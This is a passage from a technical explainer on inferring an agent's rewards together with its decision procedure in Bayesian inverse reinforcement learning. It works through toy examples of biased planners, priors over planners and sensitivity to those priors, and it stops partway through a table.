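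Both produce behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. The naive Ann walks two blocks for a doughnut she could have had next door, which makes no sense if she wanted a doughnut all along. The sophisticated Ann goes out of her way to avoid an option she could have declined. A resolute Ann, who sticks to the plan she made at home, walks past the second shop to the café, but she would have eaten at that shop if she had started her walk there. Skalse and Abate point out that a resolute agent's action can therefore depend on when it reaches a state as well as on the state itself. They also note that exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that never produces such preference reversals.

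### Mistaken beliefs

An agent may plan perfectly but with a wrong model of how the world works. The observer can represent this by replacing the true transition probabilities $T$ in the Bellman equation with the ones the agent believes, $\hat T$. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a method of this kind for neuroscience experiments in which an animal steers through a virtual world towards a target that flashes only briefly. They assume that the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong.

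An agent's beliefs can also change as it acts. Evans and colleagues give their agent a probability $p(s)$ for each possible state $s$ of the world, which it updates by Bayes' rule after an observation $o$, so that $p(s\mid o)\propto p(s)\,p(o\mid s)$. This updating helps distinguish a mistaken belief from temptation, because someone who walks to a closed shop turns away on seeing the sign and doesn't come back the next day, whereas someone who gives in to temptation may do so every day.

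Overconfident and underconfident agents systematically misjudge probabilities. Chan and colleagues model this by raising each true probability to a power $n$ and rescaling, which gives $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\propto T(s'\mid s,a)^n$. An overconfident agent with $n=2$ takes an 80% chance for 94%, and an underconfident one with $n=\tfrac12$ takes it for 67%. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, an overconfident agent took the shortest route to a reward, along the edge of a large penalty area, while an underconfident one took a long detour to avoid penalties it probably wouldn't have hit.

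An even chance stays even under this formula, so it cannot describe the overconfident student, who took a 50% chance of finishing for 90%. For that, Chan and colleagues have a formula for optimism, in which the agent inflates the probability of outcomes it would like:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\propto T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\omega\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')]}.$$

On Tuesday the student has an even chance of earning 10 or nothing by writing. With $\omega=0.22$, the student puts the chance of success at 90%. That estimate would be 99% if the paper were worth 20, and 50% if it were worth nothing. An optimist's misjudgement grows with the stakes, while an agent with the first formula misjudges the same odds by the same amount whatever the stakes.

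### Limited search

All the planners so far solve a complete planning problem, even if they put the wrong numbers into it, but real problems are often too large to solve completely. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that searches for a while, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

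The agent begins each search by drawing a budget, the number of states it will explore, from a negative binomial distribution. One can think of it as an agent that decides after each state whether to carry on, with probability $q$, and stops after deciding against it $r$ times. With $r=2$ and $q=0.95$, it explores 38 states on average. It picks the next state to explore with probability

$$P(s)\propto \exp\!\big(-[c(s)+h(s,g)]/\tau\big),$$

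where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough guess of the remaining distance to the goal $g$, and $\tau$ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it selected, which is usually a promising one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the result with a maze of locked doors, gems and single-use keys. An agent that wants the blue gem may open the first door and only then discover that it needs another key. Sometimes it can go back for one, but sometimes it has already used a key that it needed elsewhere and can never reach the gem. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes errors independently at each step, whereas this agent takes a series of sensible steps towards the wrong place and then turns round. A planner with a short fixed horizon would not reproduce this behaviour either, because in most of the maze it would find no reward within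 range and so have no reason to go anywhere.

The agent's next action depends on where it is and on the plan it is following, so the observer has to infer the plan together with the goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a newer version of the model, in which the agent improves its estimates of $Q$ with a limited search at each step, then chooses an action with Boltzmann probabilities.

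### Two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains temptation by giving one person two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, with reward $r_1$, and system 2 is slow and deliberate, with reward $r_2$. For a single decision, the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r_2(a)-\psi\,[r_1(a^*)-r_1(a)],$$

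where $a^*$ is the best action by $r_1$ and $\psi$ is the cost of self-control. Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 by $r_1$ and −1 by $r_2$, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The person has the smoothie if $\psi$ is at most 2. If the choice is about tomorrow's snack, both systems discount it, and the limit becomes $2\gamma_2/\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_1=0.5$, $\gamma_2=0.9$ and $\psi=3$, the person eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Such a person may even pay to have tomorrow's doughnut taken off the menu, which a perfect optimiser would never do.

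When decisions extend over time, the cost of self-control depends on what system 1 takes for granted about the future. In the naive version, the system 1 values assume that system 1 will control every later action. Peysakhovich shows that the person then behaves exactly like a perfect optimiser with the reward

$$r_2(s,a)-\psi\,[V_1^*(s)-Q_1^*(s,a)].$$

So an observer cannot distinguish the two explanations using records from a single environment. In a new environment, $Q_1^*$ changes, and the apparent reward changes with it. In the sophisticated version, the person maximises $V_2+\psi V_1$, and the two discount factors can produce preference reversals like those of hyperbolic discounting. In both versions, the observer must also decide which reward function represents what the person wants. Peysakhovich assumes it is $r_2$, but behaviour alone doesn't establish that.

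### Habits, rules and scripts

People do many everyday things without weighing up rewards. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian at a crossing. An observer who knows how people use crossings can predict what the pedestrian will do without knowing where they are going. The paper represents this kind of routine, or script, as a short computer program with a finite set of internal states. Each new observation can move the program to another state, and the state determines the action. To allow for deviations, the observer gives the scripted action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ among the other actions.

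A script can be treated as a planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. The recorded behaviour is then equally probable whatever the agent wants, so the observer learns nothing about the objective from it. Behaviour that stays the same when the rewards change suggests a script. If Ann still goes to the café after a new cook makes the food terrible, she is probably going out of habit.

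Between habit and calculation lies an agent that departs from its default behaviour only when there is enough to gain. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which agents trade expected utility against the cost of such departures. If the cost is the relative entropy between the agent's policy and its default policy $\pi_0$, divided by $\beta$, the calculation used earlier for maximum entropy gives

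$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Suppose Ann's default is to take the high street nine days out of ten, but she uses the two streets equally often. An observer who assumes a plain Boltzmann planner concludes that she values them equally. If the observer accounts for her default and sets $\beta=1$, they conclude that she values the back street more, by $\log 9\approx 2.2$.

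### Agents and devices

If a script can explain a record, looking for an objective may be a mistake. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the hypothesis that a system is a "device", which responds directly to its inputs, with the hypothesis that it is an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that one can explain the same system by its mechanism or by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. Physics predicts the curved path of a falling stone better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to its inputs, but a description that lists its weights would be far longer than one that says it wants to win.

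Orseau and colleagues give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. They then average the probability of the record over many possible devices, to get $M_d$, and over many possible goals, to get $M_g$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

In one test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be either a device or an agent. A device chooses its move according to what is in front of it and which way it last moved. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, but makes errors in an unknown proportion of its moves.

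Their formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the triangle moves straight ahead for 20 steps along an empty row, and this is the only shortest route to the red balloon. A device would face the same situation at each step. Averaged over all possible probabilities for the four moves, the chance that it moves straight ahead all 20 times is $3!\,20!/23!$, or 1 in 1,771. For an agent that wants the red balloon, the chance of the same 20 moves, averaged over all error rates, is 1 in 21. Multiplying by the prior of one quarter for that balloon gives 1 in 84. The record is therefore at least 21 times as probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device.

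In the experiments, the observer classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, but one that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device. This last result depends on which goals the observer considers, because avoiding walls was not one of the four.

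Whether the observer infers an agent or a device also depends on which planners it considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer considered only agents that never change their goal, it favoured the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, it favoured the agent hypothesis by an even larger margin.

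### How wide to make the list

The goal-switching triangle shows that an observer whose list of planners omits the right one can reach the wrong conclusion with great confidence. Chan and colleagues describe a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward without taking into account a bigger one further off. An observer who considers only Boltzmann-rational planners wrongly infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. Evans and colleagues make the same point about someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit, since a model can correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

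But a wider list has a cost. If $P$ is the list of planners, the reward functions that remain possible after the observer has learned the whole policy are

$$\mathcal R_P(\pi)=\{R : p(R)=\pi\ \text{for some}\ p\in P\}.$$

Adding a planner never removes a reward function from this set and may add many. Suppose the observer sees Ann walk along the back street, past the closed noodle bar, and eat at the café. In each row of the table, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café 15.

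| Planner | What else Ann values | Why she takes the back street | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | Nothing | The high street would end in a doughnut | Company past the doughnut shop |
| Optimiser who thinks the noodle bar is open | Noodles at 20 | She expects 14.6 from noodles, against 8.9 from the café by the high street | News that the bar is closed |
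| Optimiser with correct beliefs | A quiet street at 2 | Quiet and the café come to 10.0, against 8.9 by the high street | Nothing |

These three different objectives all fit this evidence perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational Ann with no special liking for noodles or quiet would also take this route on 29% of days. If Ann knows the noodle bar is closed, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles, as Evans and colleagues note about their own version.

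More varied observations would separate these explanations. On a day when the noodle bar is open, only the Ann in the second row needs to stop there. If the doughnut shop on the high street closes permanently, the sophisticated Ann goes back to the high street, but the one who likes quiet does not. So adding a planner to the list does little harm if it behaves differently from the others in some situation the observer can see. Loss aversion, in which people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, can be an exception. Chan and colleagues model it by applying a fixed function $f$ to every reward before planning. Such an agent with reward function $R$ behaves in every environment like an optimiser with reward function $f(R)$. Adding it to a list that already includes optimisers therefore creates an ambiguity that further observation cannot remove.

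Restricting each planner also helps. Daptardar and colleagues warn that inferring rewards and beliefs together is in general an ill-posed problem. They make it manageable by assuming that the agent knows how the task works and may be wrong only about certain quantities in it. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is a reason to list many kinds of planner, with a few settings of each, before refining any one.

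### Whether limits on computation are rational

A principled way to shorten the list would be to include only planners that make good use of limited thinking. Bounded rationality, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, means rationality within limits of information, mental capacity and time. Resource rationality is a stronger claim, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put forward as a way of understanding human thought as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In the notation used here, the agent has the planner that maximises

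$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^{\,p(R)}\big]-C(p),$$

where $C(p)$ is the cost of running planner $p$ and the expectation is over the problems that the agent meets. The observer can then derive the agent's errors from its costs and need not list them one by one.

This also changes what counts as a mistake. The student who rested on Monday lost one point of value. If working out the odds of finishing would have taken effort worth two points, it was sensible to skip the calculation.

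Some evidence suggests that people economise on thought in this way. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* compares players' thinking times with a chess engine's measure of how much further thought would improve the move. Players thought for longer when it would improve the move more, and they took account of the disadvantage of having less time left. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reading.

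One objection, which *The Bayesian boom* attributes to Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, is that researchers who may choose the priors and utilities can explain almost any behaviour as optimal. *Mind, rationality, and cognition* contains a similar complaint about the lack of principled limits on explaining errors away. The cost function $C$ makes this problem worse. If $C$ is zero for the observed policy and prohibitively high for every alternative, any behaviour is resource-rational for any reward function. Resource-rationality narrows the list of candidate procedures only if the observer can measure the costs separately, as one can to some extent in chess.

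Another objection is that finding the best shortcut may be harder than solving the original problem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolving resource-rational minds is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic process to complete. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reaches the same conclusion about adapting a set of simple rules of thumb so that it guarantees even minimal rationality. These results rule out a general guarantee that people's shortcuts are the best available, but they don't show that any particular shortcut is bad.

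Some errors also seem to go in the wrong direction. Evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly, yet people sometimes become more convinced after seeing it. A shortage of time or memory could explain why they update too little, but it is harder to see how it would make them update in the wrong direction.

Defenders of resource rationality accept that people's rules of thumb are not perfectly efficient, and they use the idea mainly to generate hypotheses about how people think. That is a good reason to include resource-rational planners among the candidates, but the list should also include planners that waste effort or make plain mistakes. Without them, an observer would have to explain every such mistake as something the agent wanted or something that would have taken too much effort to avoid.

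## Putting priors on decision procedures and computing the posterior

An observer with a list of planners and a list of reward functions can treat each pairing of the two as a hypothesis about the agent. Each pair assigns a probability to the recorded behaviour, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to turn a prior over pairs into a posterior. Bayesian IRL with a fixed planner needs a prior only on reward functions, but here the observer also needs a prior on planners, which can affect the posterior as much as the behaviour does.

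### The posterior over planner and reward

Let $\pi_{p,R}(a\mid s)$ be the probability that an agent with planner $p$ and reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the observer regards planner and reward function as independent beforehand, the posterior after a record $D$ of states and actions is

$$P(p,R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(p)\,P(R)\prod_t\pi_{p,R}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The transition probabilities also affect how probable the record is, but they contribute the same factor for every pair and cancel. To learn about the objective alone, the observer adds up the pairs that share a reward function:

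$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\sum_{p}P(p)\prod_t\pi_{p,R}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The sum is the likelihood of $R$. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it is undefined without $P(p)$.

A variation on Ann's walk to lunch shows why. Ben can take two roads to a café. The short one passes a doughnut shop and the long one doesn't. He prefers either the café or doughnuts, and the observer thinks the two preferences are equally likely. Today he takes the short road and stops for a doughnut.

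The observer considers two planners. A near-optimal Ben makes the better choice with probability 0.9 each time. The short road is the better choice whatever he prefers, because it is the quicker way to the café and the only way to a doughnut. A rule-of-thumb Ben takes the short road and stops at the first food, each with probability 0.9, whatever he prefers.

If Ben prefers the café, this walk has probability $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ if he is near-optimal and $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ if he follows the rule of thumb. The likelihood could be any number between the two until the observer assigns weights $P(p)$ to the planners. If Ben prefers doughnuts, the walk has probability 0.81 under both planners. So, depending on $P(p)$, the doughnut ranges from no evidence at all to evidence of 9 to 1 that he prefers doughnuts. An observer who assumes near-optimality is also using a prior, one that gives the near-optimal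 planner a probability of 1.

### One walk, many walks and a fork

Suppose the observer gives the near-optimal planner a prior of 0.8. The four pairs then have the following weights, each equal to the prior multiplied by the probability of what Ben did.

| Planner and preference | Prior | After one walk | After endless identical walks | After one walk and the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, café | 0.4 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.0324 |
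| Near-optimal, doughnuts | 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.4 | 0.0324 |
| Rule of thumb, café | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.0729 |
| Rule of thumb, doughnuts | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| *Probability that Ben prefers the café* | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.722 |
| *Probability of the rule of thumb* | 0.2 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

After one walk, the weights add up to 0.522 and those in the two café rows add up to 0.117, so the probability that Ben prefers the café is $0.117/0.522=0.224$. A second observer who sees the same walk but gives the near-optimal planner a prior of only 0.2 gets a probability of 0.451.

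| Planner and preference | Prior | After one walk | After endless identical walks | After one walk and the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, café | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Near-optimal, doughnuts | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| Rule of thumb, café | 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.4 | 0.2916 |
| Rule of thumb, doughnuts | 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.4 | 0.0324 |
| *Probability that Ben prefers the café* | 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.444 | 0.881 |
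| *Probability of the rule of thumb* | 0.8 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.952 |

The two observers still disagree however many walks of the same kind they watch. Each further walk multiplies the weight of the near-optimal café lover by 0.09 and the other three weights by 0.81. (The column for endless walks divides out the common factor.) The other three pairs predict the same acts with the same probabilities, so their weights keep the ratios they had in the prior. The first observer reaches 0.167 by the third walk and stays there. The gap between the observers grows slightly, from 0.227 after the first walk to 0.278.

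Suppose Ben sets out another day from a different place, where the road forks, with the doughnut shop in one direction and the café equally far away in the other. He passes no food before he has to choose, so both kinds of Ben pick their favourite with probability 0.9. He picks the café. This multiplies the two café weights by 0.9 and the two doughnut weights by 0.1, and the first observer's probability for the café rises from 0.224 to 0.722. The probability of the rule of thumb also rises, to 0.556, even though both planners behave identically at the fork, because only a café lover with a rule of thumb would be likely to act as Ben did on both days.

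After two walks and two days at the fork, with the same choices each time, the observers' posteriors are 0.944 and 0.985. Where two pairs predict the same acts, more of the same behaviour never removes the prior's influence, but a situation where they predict different acts can remove it quickly.

### A whole range of planners

Many planners have adjustable settings, such as the noise parameter $\beta$ of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derived a distribution over reward functions alone. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) generalised this method by adding a prior $\psi(\pi\mid R)$, a distribution over the policies the agent might follow if $R$ were its objective. Any prior over planners implies a prior of this kind, because drawing a planner at random and applying it to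 $R$ gives a random policy.

Their Lemma 1 gives the posterior on reward functions. For a finite set of them and an agent whose action depends only on the current state, it reads

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(R)\int\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi\mid R)}{\sum_{R'}P(R')\int\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\psi(\pi\mid R')}.$$

In the proof, the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the transitions. The transition probabilities are then taken outside the integrals, where they cancel. The planner appears only through $\psi$. Two observers with different accounts of the agent's psychology will therefore reach the same conclusion about the reward function if their accounts imply the same $\psi$.

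For their calculations, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the Boltzmann-rational family with an unknown $\beta$. They gave $\beta$ a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ learns more slowly from the student who rested on Monday, because the student may just be erratic. If we average over this prior, the odds that a free Monday is worth 4 rather than 2 are $\ln 2/(1-\ln 2)$, or 2.3 to 1, after one Monday of rest and 8 to 1 after three. When $\beta$ was known to be 1, the odds were 2.7 to 1 and 20 to 1.

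With many states, nobody can do these integrals by hand, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step the program

1. draws a new reward function and a new $\beta$ from the prior;
2. solves the planning problem for that reward function, to get $Q$ and hence the policy;
3. computes how probable the record is under that policy;
4. moves to the new pair with probability $\min(1,L_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{old}})$, where $L$ is the probability of the record, and otherwise stays at the old pair.

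In the long run, the program spends time at each pair in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm printed in the paper also divides by the prior, but the prior cancels in the paper's derivation. The same procedure works for different kinds of planner. With Ben's walk as the record, a program at "near-optimal, doughnuts" would accept a proposed move to "near-optimal, café" one time in nine, and a move to either rule-of-thumb pair every time.

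Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method in 100 randomly generated environments with four actions, each leading to a different quarter of the states, and also in random mazes. The demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, with varying amounts of noise. The researchers drew 10,000 samples for each demonstration, computed the best policy for the inferred reward function, and added up that policy's regret over all states under the demonstrator's true reward function. The recovered policy did better than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Three earlier methods, including those of Ng and Russell and of Ramachandran and Amir, did not on average improve on the demonstrator.

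The observer can outperform the demonstrator because the prior treats rare actions as slips. If the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time, the observer infers that left is better and goes left every time. This is an improvement only if the rare actions are slips. In these experiments they were, because the demonstrators came from the same Boltzmann-rational family that the prior assumed. The results show that the computation works when the prior includes the true planner, but they provide no evidence about a rule-of-thumb agent like Ben, whose most frequent action may be the one he would rather not have taken.

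### Why flexible classes lose ground

After Ben's first walk, the first observer's probability for the rule of thumb rose from 0.2 to 0.310. The walk had a probability of 0.81 under the rule of thumb. It was just as likely for a near-optimal Ben who loves doughnuts, but before the walk the observer considered both preferences equally likely, so its probability under the near-optimal class was only $0.5\times0.09+0.5\times0.81=0.45$.

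This average is the *marginal likelihood* of a class, defined in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) as the probability of generating the data with settings drawn at random from the prior. For a decision class $c$ with settings $\theta$ it is

$$P(D\mid c)=\sum_R P(R)\int P(D\mid c,\theta,R)\,P(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta.$$

The probabilities that a class assigns to all possible records must add up to one, so a class that could produce many different records can't assign much probability to each. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) illustrates this with three models. One concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes, one covers a moderate range, and one covers nearly everything. If the data fall just outside the narrow range, the moderate model assigns them the highest probability, although the widest model covers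 them too.

Statisticians often call this effect an automatic Occam's razor. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1992 by David MacKay and by William Jefferys and James Berger, and discusses whether one should also penalise complex models by hand. An observer who gives flexible planners a low prior because they are flexible does penalise them twice, once in the prior and once in the average. There may be good reasons for a low prior, but the ability to explain anything is already accounted for. (A preference for simple explanations also doesn't solve the deeper problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, which comes up later.)

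The size of the penalty depends on choices that may look harmless, such as how many dishes could be Ben's favourite. Suppose the short road ends at a food hall rather than a café, so that his favourite could be doughnuts or any of nine other dishes further on, all equally likely. The near-optimal class now puts only a tenth of its weight on doughnut lovers. After many walks that end in a doughnut, the first observer's probability for the rule of thumb settles at $0.2/(0.2+0.08)=0.714$, compared with 0.333 before, even though Ben's behaviour is the same. *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2018) warns that comparisons between models are typically sensitive to the priors on their parameters, including parameters "deep within a hierarchy".

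In a large study of political choices, *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) inferred each person's preferences and decision strategy together. They asked Americans to choose between pairs of immigrants to admit, Senate candidates to vote for and climate policies to adopt. Each option had six attributes with two possible values each, and each person made 30 choices in each domain. The researchers considered four strategies. The first, which they treat as rational, is to weigh and add up all the attributes. The second, called "take the best", is to look only at the most important attribute on which the options differ. The third is to count attributes without weighting them, and the fourth is to guess.

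Banavar and Bansak also tested their model on simulated people whose strategies they knew. When a simulated person weighed every attribute but cared far more about one than the rest, the model confidently classified that person as taking the best. The two strategies predict the same choices here, but weighing everything could also have produced many other patterns, so averaging would be expected to favour the narrower strategy. The model's confidence therefore shows that taking the best predicted the choices with less flexibility, not that the person ignored the other five attributes. Banavar and Bansak limit their strongest claims to behaviour consistent with a strategy.

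### Computing the posterior in larger problems

With four pairs, the observer can list them all. This method, called enumeration, gives the exact answer for the pairs listed, but it quickly becomes impractical. Six unknown numbers with ten possible values each make a million possible agents, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each.

Sampling avoids visiting every pair, but if the program proposes pairs from the prior and the record is long, almost every proposal explains the record far worse than the current pair, so the program hardly ever moves. It still has to solve a full planning problem for each proposal it rejects. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this planning by proposing values of $Q$ instead of rewards. The Bellman equation then gives the reward function from $Q$ in one step, whereas calculating $Q$ from $R$ requires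 solving the equation. The method assumes that the agent chooses by its optimal $Q$ values. A naive hyperbolic discounter doesn't, so that planner would need its own derivation.

A faster approach is variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) approximates the posterior over $Q$ with a Gaussian that allows the values of different actions to be correlated. The correlations matter because behaviour gives much more information about the differences between $Q$ values than about their levels.

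Bajgar and colleagues tested the approximation in 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a much slower sampler and only 52.1% for an earlier variational method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar. The new method also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated.

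Intervals that reflect the observer's actual uncertainty also help in deciding what to watch next. In *active* IRL, the observer chooses the situation in which to see the agent act, for instance the one with the highest expected information gain about the reward function. After Ben's first walk, the first observer can expect to learn 0.05 bits about his preference from another walk and 0.39 bits from a day at the fork, where one bit would settle a question with two equally likely answers. The observer can therefore calculate, before Ben chooses, that a day at the fork should be about eight times as informative as another walk.

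Bajgar and colleagues found that their program needed far less data to learn to land a simulated spacecraft when they chose situations this way rather than at random. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Chan and van der Schaar's uncertainty estimates were unreliable for this purpose, so it instead reruns a sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

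These recent methods all assume a single Boltzmann-rational planner, usually with a known $\beta$, so their uncertainty about the reward function is conditional on that planner. After one walk, an observer who used only the near-optimal planner would report a 10% chance that Ben prefers the café. After two, the observer would report 1.2%, and would become more certain with every further doughnut. An observer with several planners could run such a method once for each and weight the results by their marginal likelihoods, but the marginal likelihoods are often harder to compute than the posteriors.

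### Where the prior can come from

An observer who does not want to assume a particular family of errors can instead put a prior on how much the agent loses by acting suboptimally. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) suggest this in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, where they call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify". The observer first infers the agent's policy from the record, then assumes that the policy's regret is below some $\varepsilon$ in every state and puts a prior on $\varepsilon$. For each value of $\varepsilon$, the reward functions that satisfy this bound share all the probability in proportion to their prior weight.

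For the student who rests on Monday, the regret is 1 if a free Monday is worth 2, and 0 if it is worth 4. Suppose the prior on $\varepsilon$ is exponential with a mean of 1. With probability 0.632, $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and only the second reward function qualifies. Otherwise both qualify, and each gets half of the remaining 0.368. The probability that a free Monday is worth 4 is $0.632+0.184=0.816$. This prior allows both systematic and random errors, as long as they cause little regret. But once the observer knows the policy, watching more Mondays won't change the 0.816, because it comes from the prior on $\varepsilon$ and the prior weights of the two reward functions.

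An observer can learn about one person's planner from other people's behaviour. In a *hierarchical* prior, each person's planner and reward function come from a population whose make-up is unknown, and the observer learns about the population and its members together. *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* describes a common version, in which the shares of the population in each class have a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions. The observer starts with a count of one for each class, then adds each person's probability of belonging to that class.

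Suppose the observer has watched 20 of Ben's neighbours in enough situations to be nearly certain that 2 are near-optimal and 18 follow the rule of thumb. The counts become 3 and 19, so the prior that Ben is near-optimal is $3/22$, or 0.136, and is now based on observations of people like him instead of a guess. After seeing him take one walk, the observer should put the probability that he prefers the café at 0.468.

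The settings within a class can be learned from the group too. Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, objected to the usual practice of fitting each model to everyone, because people who use a different model then distort the estimates. They estimate the group's typical setting for model $k$ as

$$a_k=\frac{a_0+\sum_n r_{kn}\,\theta_{kn}}{1+\sum_n r_{kn}},$$

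where $a_0$ is the prior average, $\theta_{kn}$ is the setting that fits person $n$ best on average, and $r_{kn}$ is the probability that person $n$ uses model $k$. Someone who almost certainly uses another model hardly counts. In tests on synthetic and real data, this gave smaller errors in the settings and made the comparison of models less sensitive to outliers.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf put a hierarchical prior on reward functions. In simulations with 20 tasks, each with its own reward function drawn from a common distribution, their program recovered better policies than one that treated all demonstrations as having the same objective, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. They also required the rewards in each task to sum to one, a convention that separates the strength of the agent's preferences from its noise.

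However, observing a population doesn't help if everyone is in the same situation. Suppose the observer knows only that 63% of people who set out for lunch along Ben's route take the short road and stop for a doughnut. Let $q$ be the share of near-optimal people and $c$ the share who prefer the café, and assume the two are unrelated. The expected proportion of stops is $0.81-0.72\,qc$, so the observer can infer that $qc=0.25$ but nothing more about either share.

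| Near-optimal | Prefer the café | Proportion who stop | Probability that someone who stopped prefers the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 63% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 63% | 100% |

Observing the same population at the fork would help to choose between these rows, because the proportion who pick the café there is $0.1+0.8c$, from which we can calculate $c$ and therefore $q$. Observing more lunches would not help, even if we observed a million.

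The share of people using each strategy in one setting may also be a poor guide to the share in another. Banavar and Bansak classified 53.7% of their participants as taking the best and 29.8% as weighing everything. When they let some attributes be the same for both options, the figures changed to 44.6% and 39.9%. For between two-thirds and three-quarters of participants, the most likely strategy differed between political domains, and neither demographics nor self-reported interest consistently predicted it. Classification errors may explain some of this variation. In the simulations without noise, the model correctly classified people who weighed several attributes 93% of the time when the options differed on every attribute and 69% of the time when they didn't.

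If people do change strategy, the prior also has to specify how long they keep using the same planner. The calculation for Ben assumed that he uses the same one every day. Suppose instead that he is near-optimal on a random 80% of days and follows the rule of thumb on the rest. A café lover then has a probability of $0.8\times0.09+0.2\times0.81=0.234$ of taking the short road and stopping on any given day, compared with 0.81 for a doughnut lover. The first walk again gives 0.224, but the second lowers the probability that he prefers the café to 0.077. Further walks bring it towards zero instead of 0.167, because a café lover who is near-optimal on some days would eventually have walked past the shop. The observers' conclusion from a long series of identical walks thus depends on an assumption that they may never have written down. The probability of 0.722 from the day at the fork is the same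 under either assumption, because both planners behave alike there.

### Reporting how much the prior matters

Since the prior on planners can determine the answer, the observer should report how the conclusion changes with that prior. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to specify a range of plausible priors and give the resulting range of conclusions. If $q$ is now the prior on the near-optimal planner, the probability that Ben prefers the café is $(9-8q)/(18-8q)$ after one walk and $(9-8q)/(10-8q)$ after a walk and the fork.

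| Prior on near-optimal | One walk | Endless walks | One walk and the fork | Two walks and two forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
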